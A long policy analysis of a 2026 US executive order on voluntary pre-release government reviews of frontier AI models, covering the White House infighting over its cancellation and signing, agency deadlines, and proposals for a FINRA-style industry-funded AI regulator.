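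Defense One also overstated the clause by reporting that it forbids agencies to impose licensing. The clause limits only how officials may use section 3, and section 5(a) expressly preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic ten days later a stark contradiction of the order. The controls did undercut the order's assurance to developers, but Commerce relied on export control law, which the wording of the order did not affect.

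The leaked draft already contains the clause on federal hiring, at section 2(f), although The Washington Times reported that it was new in June. Both versions set a 60-day deadline for expanding the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment program. Frazier and Rozenshtein also described the clause on 26 May, a week before Trump signed the order. The June version of the clause differs only in spelling out "United States".

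### How a developer would use the process

The order sets out a sequence of steps but leaves the details to the voluntary framework, which the White House has not published. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of them from people briefed on the government's meetings with companies on 4 August. Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, plans to give trusted partners a powerful new model on 1 December 2026.

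1. On 5 October, Larkspur asks the government whether its unfinished model is a covered frontier model. The framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either quality. If Larkspur planned to release the model openly, the framework would not apply.
2. On 19 October, the NSA director decides that the model is over the threshold. Larkspur might have waited longer, because the order sets no deadline for this decision. Officials share the results of the assessment with Larkspur only "as appropriate".
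3. On 1 November, Larkspur gives the government access to a nearly finished version, since officials have encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. The model stays in a high-security environment with limits on which employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.
4. During November, Larkspur and the government choose the trusted partners. By early August roughly 100 organizations had early access to models, according to De Mooy, although the government had published no criteria for choosing them.
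5. On 1 December, the 30 days end and the partners receive the model. Larkspur then picks a date for the public release, perhaps 15 January 2027.

Under the May draft, a full-length review starting the same day would have lasted until 30 January 2027. The partners would have waited another 60 days, and Larkspur would have missed its public release date as well.

Larkspur can leave at any step without breaking the law, and the order gives officials no power to block the release. It is much less clear what would happen if the NSA found something alarming on day 29. De Mooy notes that the government has not defined when the period starts, what would justify extending it or what happens when it ends. A developer also cannot appeal. De Mooy proposes that the release should go ahead by default when the period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons in writing.

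### The 30-day and 60-day deadlines

The 30-day tasks were due on 2 July and the 60-day tasks on 1 August. Agencies did better on the main tasks than they had under Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. By late April, they had neither completed nor announced three steps due on 11 March under the December order, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

CISA (2026) acted first, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. It directs federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. According to CyberScoop, agencies weigh four criteria: whether the flaw affects a publicly exposed system, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, whether the attack would give the attacker control, and whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. Hardening federal systems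 was only part of CISA's task, and in late July the law firm K&L Gates still expected further directives under the order, so CISA may not have finished the whole task on time.

The Treasury probably set up the clearinghouse late, though the evidence is ambiguous. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 July, twelve days after the 2 July deadline. The White House (2026) said then that the clearinghouse, which it named Gold Eagle, had already begun to take in reports of flaws, but did not say when it was formed. The Treasury may therefore have met the deadline and announced the clearinghouse afterwards.

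Accounts also differ on who runs it. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* named the Treasury as its manager, while SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said which agency would handle daily operations. Both can be right if the Treasury is responsible for the program and another agency handles its daily operations.

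A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle uses closed frontier models, including Mythos, to look for software flaws. It sends selected reports to VINCE, a disclosure platform that a center at Carnegie Mellon University has run since 2020. Researchers and software vendors can use VINCE to work on a fix before the flaw becomes public. Gold Eagle coordinates this work but cannot order a company to repair anything.

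By 29 July the government had not explained how companies could take part or how it would protect what they submitted. K&L Gates warned that the main legal protections for sharing such information come from a 2015 law due to lapse on 30 September, and that a report sent through a university platform might not qualify for them. Funding was also uncertain, as the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the clearinghouse to give some help in deciding which flaws to fix first.

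A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 3 August 2026). On 4 August, Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the framework's details. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text. If so, agencies that had quarreled over who should test models still produced a joint framework in 60 days. This weakens the case that internal division alone was holding oversight back, although outsiders cannot judge how much the agencies settled.

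On 4 August officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies but would not publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The order requires the benchmark, but not the framework, to be classified. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that the order doesn't require the framework to be published either. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

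Secrecy makes a voluntary system harder to join. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that companies worried firms left out of the briefing would stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about the terms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner could not establish which models it covered, or whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments.

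## Who persuaded the president to cancel and then to sign

Trump refused to sign an order on 21 May and signed a nearly identical one on 2 June. The public record of those twelve days consists only of his remarks to reporters, a few posts on X, and some statements from companies and the White House. Nearly everything else comes from officials and industry figures who spoke anonymously, and many of them had taken a side.

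### Hassett's comparison with drug approval

The dispute became public on 6 May, when Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying a process to keep risky models off the market until they were proved safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Politico had reported the day before that the White House was considering a review that companies might have to pass.

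Wiles replied that night in the fourth post on an account she had opened the week before, promising to rely on "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". The next day a senior White House official complained that people had taken Hassett a little out of context, and described the officials who wanted regulation as a small minority, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026). Daniel Castro, who heads a think tank funded partly by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, said companies were alarmed because if the government approved one company's model and held back a competitor's, the competitor could lose weeks or months of access to the market.

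Hassett then retreated, telling CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). So both Hassett and Wiles had publicly distanced themselves from anything like drug approval before the May draft reached the companies, though Wiles later led the effort to get an order signed. A former federal official said in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that the administration had trapped itself with its own rhetoric, because it had come to office opposing guardrails and now had no other word for what it wanted to do.

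### How officials prepared the draft

Cairncross's office had begun meeting the large AI companies at the end of April. Politico, as summarized by TechCentral.ie, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording and said which terms they could not accept, and that the office's lawyers asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements. Politico's source added that the order never went through the usual agency review. But Kahn reported that officials from several departments had negotiated the language for weeks. Both accounts can be true if those officials negotiated informally, in which case some AI companies commented on an order that many agencies never formally reviewed.

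Officials also consulted Sacks, whose role had been unclear since he stepped down as AI czar in March. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that he had left the administration, while Axios still called him a current adviser. Shortly before stepping down, he had publicly urged the administration to find a way out of the war with Iran. TechCrunch's *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026) noted that he did not address whether the two were connected. He kept his access to Trump on AI after the change.

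In the days before the planned signing, Cairncross, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the Staff Secretary, Will Scharf, briefed Sacks on the order. Sacks told them he could accept it but wanted a shorter period of government access, according to an official quoted in *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. Scharf, whose job includes checking for objections, therefore had some reason to think Sacks would not oppose the order.

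The White House shared the draft with industry representatives late on Tuesday 19 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reports that industry officials had pushed for 14 days of early access instead of 90. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the following afternoon, though officials were still arguing late that night about how heavily the order would burden the industry.

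### The cancellation on 21 May

Trump told reporters on Thursday morning that he had postponed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that he cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Görgen wrote that he cancelled an hour before the signing, but Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, also report that he called it off hours ahead. The White House emailed the guests an apology and promised to contact them about a new date.

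On the record, Trump presented the decision as his own. He mentioned the lead over China and said the order "could have been a blocker" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next day he told Politico, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself." He did not name a clause he disliked. He may have acted out of conviction, but he also confirmed that other people had been raising objections with him.

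Sacks certainly had objections. A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks began to voice them on Wednesday night, then phoned Trump on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. The account of the call therefore rests on anonymous sources, but several outlets reported it, and it fits his public position. In a post on X the following week, he wrote that Trump understood unnecessary regulation to be the biggest threat to American innovation.

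Sacks feared that voluntary reviews would become compulsory. He also reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that the order could delay small updates to existing models. Officials who had worked on the draft answered that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. When Sacks warned that a future administration could abuse the system, they replied that the order would not bind a future administration. This is a fair reply, because a later president could sign a stricter order whether or not Trump had signed this one. It is unclear whether Trump heard any of these replies before he decided.

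A more ordinary problem was that too few chief executives could come. The guest list began to circulate only on Wednesday afternoon, according to NBC News' *Trump scraps signing of landmark executive order regulating AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Zuckerberg had all said they could not attend, and their companies planned to send more junior executives. Four people told Cai and colleagues that the absences contributed to the delay. Some of the sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also mentioned the absences.

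Embarrassment over absent executives could explain why Trump put off the ceremony, but not why he criticized the order in public or why officials cut the access period before he signed. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that several of the absent executives had signaled support for the order, so their absence was probably not a protest.

### When Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump

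Three people told The Washington Post that tech leaders, including Musk and Zuckerberg, had warned Trump that the vetting system could hold back a technology central to the economy. Axios reported that both men, like Sacks, spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which would have been early enough to affect the decision. But one of the Post's sources said the two men's calls came on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had announced the postponement.

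Musk and Zuckerberg both deny changing Trump's mind. Musk called the Post's report false and wrote that he still did not know what was in the order, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Meta said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the cancellation.

The account from the Post's source could reconcile most of this. The source said Trump postponed the signing after speaking with Sacks and other industry leaders, took calls from Musk and Zuckerberg in the afternoon, and then told his staff that the order could not move forward. The denials cover only the postponement, so Musk and Meta could be telling the truth about the timing, and the calls could still have hardened Trump's position.

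Musk's claim that he did not know what was in the draft is plausible, since Frazier and Rozenshtein list five companies whose leaders were invited, and xAI is not one of them. But he could have objected to government vetting in general without reading the draft, and that is the objection the Post's sources described.

The lobbying may have worked through Trump's own aides rather than phone calls, in which case a list of his calls would not show it. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks succeeded because they could appeal to "accelerationists" in government, who want AI to develop quickly with little regulation. Semafor's sources placed some of these accelerationists in Vice President JD Vance's office and at the National Economic Council. Hassett runs that council, so some of his own officials apparently opposed an order he had publicized two weeks earlier. Kahn also mentions reported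 attempts to get Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump.

The evidence that Sacks helped to stop the signing is therefore strong, but it is much weaker for Musk and Zuckerberg. For those two, the outlets disagree on the order of events, which would determine whether they caused the cancellation.

### Companies on both sides

OpenAI supported the order, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. Its top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was less specific on the record. He told reporters the week before that OpenAI believed in working with the government on safe deployment, which endorsed the aim but not a particular text. Kahn reported that Anthropic had also indicated support for the voluntary testing.

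A senior White House official told Politico that all the companies had agreed to abide by the process, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*. But the industry had asked for 14 days, and in WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, several AI executives said that their companies might not be ready to share models 90 days ahead. A company can agree to follow a voluntary process and still ask for a shorter one, so the official may have been right that the companies agreed but too optimistic about how willingly they did.

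The industry disagreed about more than the number of days. If the anonymous accounts are right, OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to accept government reviews, while the heads of Meta and xAI objected to the vetting system itself.

### The factions of late May

After the cancellation, officials described three camps to Politico. Sacks wanted the lightest regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, mainly to keep them away from China. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position, favoring a voluntary system that would let the government see new models first, though one official thought Wiles was more hawkish than that. Cairncross was trying to write something that both the industry and the security agencies could accept.

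Other reporters described the factions differently. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and a pro-industry faction. That dispute is more about who does the testing than about how strict it should be. WIRED found that the Pentagon had played a minor role, and that Michael mostly wanted it to get early access to new models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also played little part, partly because CAISI already gave him such access.

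By October Michael sided with Sacks, which is a reason to be cautious about sorting officials into camps. The same official can want tight control over who gets Mythos, early access for his own department, and few rules for American companies. A senior White House official later told WIRED that the argument had "ten sides".

Trump also faced pressure from outside the White House. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and other supporters had urged him to make testing compulsory. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the president's team was united.

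### The meeting of 1 June and the private signing

Officials who wanted the order never accepted that the cancellation was final. "This isn't canceled, it's postponed," one told Politico, adding that a clause might change or someone might persuade Trump. Wiles, together with Bessent and Cairncross, took charge of the group trying to revive the order. Bessent met Amodei and other AI executives to look for a way forward.

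Bessent also wanted an order because he hoped to explore a similar framework for advanced AI with China, and those talks had to wait until the administration settled its domestic policy, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. If that is accurate, part of the pressure to sign came from foreign policy, independent of what any company wanted.

The aides who spoke to WIRED saw Trump as the main obstacle. One official said that ending the infighting would matter only "if it gets Trump to yes". Executives at several of the largest AI companies, whom WIRED did not name, helped win his agreement. They told the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever. They were evidently pressing for some kind of order less than two weeks after other people in their industry had reportedly helped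 to stop one.

Officials worked through the weekend. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a meeting at the White House, and Sacks joined by phone. Trump came to think that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day period, and he gave his approval that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning. Industry sources told Axios that negotiations were still going on that morning, possibly because they had not heard of Trump's decision.

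Trump signed later that day without a ceremony, Fortune reported. Anthropic publicly welcomed the order as an important step. Huston credited the president's "commonsense approach of collaborating with industry".

### Who won the June negotiation

WIRED's sources called the signing a victory for Wiles. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from the lobbying firm BGR, quoted its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, who called the signing a minor win for the tech industry and for Sacks. CSIS also saw it as a victory for accelerationists. These verdicts are partly compatible, because Wiles got an order that Trump had refused to sign, and Sacks got the shorter period he had asked for before the cancellation.

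Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the 30-day period and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing. But the leaked draft, which Trump rejected, was already voluntary and contained that clause. Sacks either won those points before 21 May or received credit for them afterward. If he won them earlier, the draft he phoned Trump to stop already met most of his demands.

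Sacks also reportedly secured an understanding that the order would cover only models with a real jump in cyber ability. The signed text contains no such change, but the White House science office publicly endorsed a narrow reading on 2 June when, according to NewsBusters, it denied that the government was overseeing all new models. Officials had already told Sacks in May that minor updates would not face delays, so they may not have given up anything new.

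### Which explanation fits each step

| Step | Best explanation | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Officials back away from drug-style approval, 6–13 May | Internal division: Hassett announced a plan that his colleagues had not agreed on | Why almost nobody defended him, which suggests that conviction also played a part |
| The White House invites guests while staff still argue, 20 May | Internal division | Why Sacks first accepted the draft and then turned against it |
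| Trump cancels the signing, 21 May | Conviction and company influence, about equally | Why he let his staff plan a ceremony for an order that he disliked |
| Officials cut the access period to 30 days | Company influence or limited legal power | Why 30 days, when the industry had asked for 14 |
| Trump signs, 2 June | Limited legal power, with company influence: a voluntary review needs companies that will join | Whether the shorter period or the new round of persuasion changed his mind |

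The theory that Trump acted from conviction is weakest at explaining why he signed. A president who simply hated regulation had no need to return to the subject, yet Trump signed a text that differed from the rejected one mainly in a number. He may have hated slow releases more than review, which would explain why the number mattered so much.

The two decisions were also made differently. In May, Sacks reached Trump alone, and the officials who had prepared the order learned of it afterward. In June, Sacks argued his case in a meeting with Wiles and Bessent, and Trump approved the order the same night. The decision held once the opposing sides had discussed it together, which supports Frazier and Rozenshtein's complaint about the lack of a process. But officials had already shortened the access period by then, so the meeting alone does not explain the outcome.

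It is impossible to tell from anonymous accounts how much each person influenced the decisions. Officials whose planned signing was canceled had an incentive to blame a former colleague rather than criticize Trump. The source who told Axios that the order was "unnecessary" clearly did not want it. Sacks's allies benefit if he gets credit for the 30 days. It also helps Musk and Meta if nobody thinks they can veto policy with a phone call.

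There are also fewer independent accounts than the amount of coverage suggests. Gulf News, TechCentral.ie, The Daily Beast and SiliconANGLE largely relayed reporting by Politico, the Post and a few others, which may have spoken to some of the same people. Dated drafts from the last week of May would show when the 30-day period first appeared and who proposed it, but not whether Trump would have signed on 21 May if Sacks had not called.

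## The proposal for an industry-funded regulator, stalled in August 2026

Within weeks of the June order, the government had restricted Anthropic and OpenAI by other means, and developers still had no published rules to follow. In July, a different proposal gained support in the industry and the administration. AI companies would fund a self-regulatory organization, which would write and enforce rules for its members under government supervision. The chief executive of a leading AI laboratory was promoting the proposal and several rivals praised it, but the order to create the organization stalled in August.

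### Industry complaints in late June

Paul Lekas, who runs public policy at a trade group representing some leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS. He did not want each release to depend on a one-off license. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the new system "almost vibes-based" and said it had nearly stopped new releases. The disruption was short, and the government had lifted both companies' restrictions by mid-July.

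Industry representatives also told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers because it might respond with export controls. The praise that followed in July is therefore harder to interpret, since a company that fears arbitrary treatment has reason to welcome almost any settled procedure, including one it would have opposed a year earlier.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

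The model for the new body was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that regulates US securities brokers. Fees from more than 3,200 member firms fund it. FINRA writes and enforces rules for those firms, licenses securities professionals, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It can investigate, fine or expel members. Most brokers can't do business without membership, so expulsion may put a firm out of the industry.

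The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and can add to or delete from them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

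Congress built this arrangement over about half a century. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, starts with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The Maloney Act extended the approach to trading outside the exchanges and led to FINRA's predecessor. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over rules and discipline. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy adds in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that Congress did not generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983.

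So the duty to join, the legal force of the rules and the power to bar a firm from the market all depend on statute. AI companies could found, fund and staff a similar body now without a statute, but no developer would have to join it.

### The versions for AI

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the Office of Management and Budget, proposed a FINRA for AI in April and published a detailed design on 30 July. Any entity with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the body. Foreign developers would have to follow its rules but could not vote on them. Part of CAISI would supervise the body and could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, then write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one. Companies that provide computing power would pay a charge to fund the body, so it would not depend heavily on any one developer.

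Suppose Larkspur, the invented company from earlier, disputes a finding that its new model breaks a safety rule. Under Thomas's design, the body's enforcement staff would first try to agree on a fix with the company. If that failed, the body would hold a formal hearing, and Larkspur could appeal the result to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. The body could order extra testing or stricter monitoring. The supervisor would mostly handle heavier penalties, such as large fines or the suspension of a model already in use.

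Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI policy in June. Google adopted the FINRA structure, calling its version "FARO", and wanted it to cover foreign models, with countries eventually recognizing each other's tests. OpenAI argued for building on CAISI's expertise. Anthropic preferred an approach modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Coin Insider, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory outside audits of models above a compute threshold, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Models that failed could be blocked from release, or withdrawn if already released.

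Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, published his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July, after months of private briefings for officials and rival developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes two stages. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved effective, all frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, and he hoped to have it running before the end of the year.

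Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which Wiles was reviewing. According to the article, which Claims Journal reprinted, the regulator would report to the SEC. Officials hoped to satisfy both banks worried about AI-assisted hacking and developers tired of improvised restrictions. Both industries would help set the standards. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. Officials were working faster because the Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model that rivaled more expensive American ones and caused AI shares to fall.

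| | Thomas's July design | Hassabis's plan | Plan developed with Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | An agency in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI | The federal government | The SEC |
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary, then compulsory | Unclear |
| Funding | A charge on providers of computing power | Leading AI companies | Unclear |
| Control | A board with an independent majority | A board with an independent majority | AI and financial companies help to set standards |

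The choice of the SEC was odd. Kahn (2026) wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* that it was chosen because no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. That claim is too strong, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a comparable body for the electricity grid. The SEC's authority over FINRA comes from securities law, which does not cover the safety of AI models. Thomas also doubts that the SEC has the technical knowledge or the security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

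### Conflicts of interest and small companies

FINRA's record is the critics' best evidence against copying it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the firms that fund it, Kahn reports, and its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year it could apply that label to high-risk firms, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 that qualified. FINRA is now moving certain firms from a four-year to a six-year examination cycle, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*.

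An AI regulator could be easier to capture than FINRA because, as Hoefer points out, it might start with only a handful of members. FINRA can manage if one of its three thousand brokers threatens to stop cooperating, but a body with five members could not, especially if membership were voluntary.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to companies paying credit-rating agencies to rate their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that funders outside the industry pay for writing the standards, AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work evaluate the models. Each developer now decides what testers may see, one release at a time. Under the proposal, companies would commit both money and access to their models in a single multiyear agreement, so that they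 could not quietly withdraw either.

Thomas relies more on the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. He also expects rivals to want each other examined, because any given rule burdens some developers more than others. That seems plausible for rules that affect companies unequally, but rivalry would give less protection to a rule that every member wants dropped.

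A regulator's board can also lose its independent majority. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article on a small website, reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. This would undo a safeguard that dates from a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. If the report is right, designers of an AI version should want Congress to write the board's composition into law.

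Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but, like other critics of voluntary oversight, told Kahn's readers that there has to be a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role but argues that they can't replace public oversight.

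Small companies have a separate worry, since established members would gain from rules that kept newcomers out, as Stigler's theory predicts. Thomas therefore lets the supervisor decide who must join. He also argues that taking part would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. That addresses the worry for a new frontier developer, but not for a small company that builds a product on a foreign open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Under Thomas's plan, whoever deploys such a model in the United States pays for compliance and safety testing, although a public registry of models already tested at public expense would reduce the cost. Hoefer would exempt startups that use someone else's model. He would also make Congress vote again after five years on whether to keep any compulsory system, to prevent it from becoming a cartel.

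### Private power without a statute

If Congress made membership or certification compulsory, a private body could decide whether a company may sell a product that took years and billions of dollars to build. Frazier explains that Congress generally cannot give private parties coercive power without oversight, so a federal agency would have to supervise the body closely. But close supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. He thinks this has already happened in the securities industry, where the SEC has gradually taken over more of the decisions.

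Frazier would split the job among several specialized bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to CISA, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum tests, and private experts would do the testing. An agency would either make any decision to fine a company or block a model, or review the decision before it took effect. The drawback is that a general-purpose model can be dangerous in several ways, and its developer would then have to deal with several regulators.

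A more basic objection is that FINRA itself may be unlawful. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA's officials exercise federal executive power without having been appointed as the Constitution requires. The Washington Legal Foundation, where Morgan is a lawyer, made the same argument to the federal appeals court in Washington in July.

Courts have been more cautious. In 2024 the same appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the merits. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. An AI body would therefore have a fair chance in court if an agency reviewed its serious penalties before they took effect.

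Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), presidents can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that a private board is the best remaining protection against political interference because the president can't dismiss its members. Opponents of such a board consider that independence unconstitutional, and the Washington Legal Foundation cites *Slaughter* in its case against FINRA.

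Thomas agrees with the critics that an executive order alone could not create the full system. Congress would have to make membership compulsory, give the rules legal force and exempt the companies' cooperation from antitrust law. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would protect them from antitrust liability. He also suggests that agencies could require federal contractors to follow CAISI-approved standards. These steps would give the body some influence over companies that want government business but very little over other companies.

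### The August draft and what followed

By August officials had turned the idea into a draft executive order. Two people who had seen the draft told The Information that it called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that produce state-of-the-art models, and had circulated inside the administration in the preceding weeks. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the planned body as a public-private organization that would supervise model releases, and reported on 28 August that work on the draft had apparently stalled. It is unclear whether the draft kept the SEC as supervisor or made participation mandatory.

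The administration was still debating the proposal on 2 September, according to Axios. That week, however, American officials at a G20 meeting in North Carolina were urging other governments not to create new organizations to oversee AI. David Sacks told the ministers there that he opposed a new regulatory body and that "a thicket of laws" already applied to the technology.

Senior officials had been meeting almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (17 September 2026). A lack of senior attention to AI oversight therefore doesn't explain why the draft stalled. The frequent meetings could mean that officials were making progress on something else or that they kept failing to agree, though by late September they had at least produced the voluntary accord.

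In October, Scott Kupor told Curi that the president's task force might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. This would still divide regulation by subject, as in Frazier's plan, but might not include his private bodies. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews continued.

Chris Fall, the director of CAISI, the office that Thomas wanted to turn into a supervisor, resigned in July after about three months. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at the center, by then renamed to include "Super Intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office. People who hoped the center could supervise an industry body at some distance from politics had reason to worry. By early December, Trump had still not signed an order creating such a body.

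### Whether companies backed the idea or the draft

This order should have advanced easily if industry opposition blocks such orders. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk of SpaceX called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". Even Sacks said in July that the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI.

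Musk and Altman were praising an essay by Hassabis, which came before the administration's draft order. Musk committed only to discussions, and Altman made no commitment. The order probably grew out of Bessent's plan, which differed from Hassabis's in ways that matter to a developer. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts to hold most of the board seats, while Bessent's plan gave financial companies a part in setting the standards and put a securities regulator in charge. An AI company could easily want Hassabis's plan and dislike Bessent's.

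The companies also differed on the design. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) found that the laboratory chiefs it compared wanted national rules for the most dangerous models but disagreed about whether the government should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the day the agency opened. Kahn's account of the plan's supporters does not mention Mark Zuckerberg or Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The reported support therefore covered only part of the industry, though the omission does not show that either man opposed the plan.

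The case therefore counts against the idea that orders succeed whenever the industry approves of them. A few people with access to Trump may still be able to block them, and Sacks is the obvious candidate. His two statements are consistent if he prefers an industry body to a government regulator, and no new regulator to either. But there is no evidence that he acted on that preference in August, as he reportedly had in May. He may also have put his view more strongly in September than he did in private, because he was speaking to foreign ministers whom the administration was trying to talk out of regulating.

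Division within the administration is at least as good an explanation for the stall. The Commerce Department was in charge of model testing and export controls, and a plan developed with the Treasury secretary's help would have given the SEC a large role in the same field. However, nobody has publicly connected the reported rivalry between Commerce and the White House technology policy office to the draft, and a White House spokesperson dismissed the reports as "fake news".

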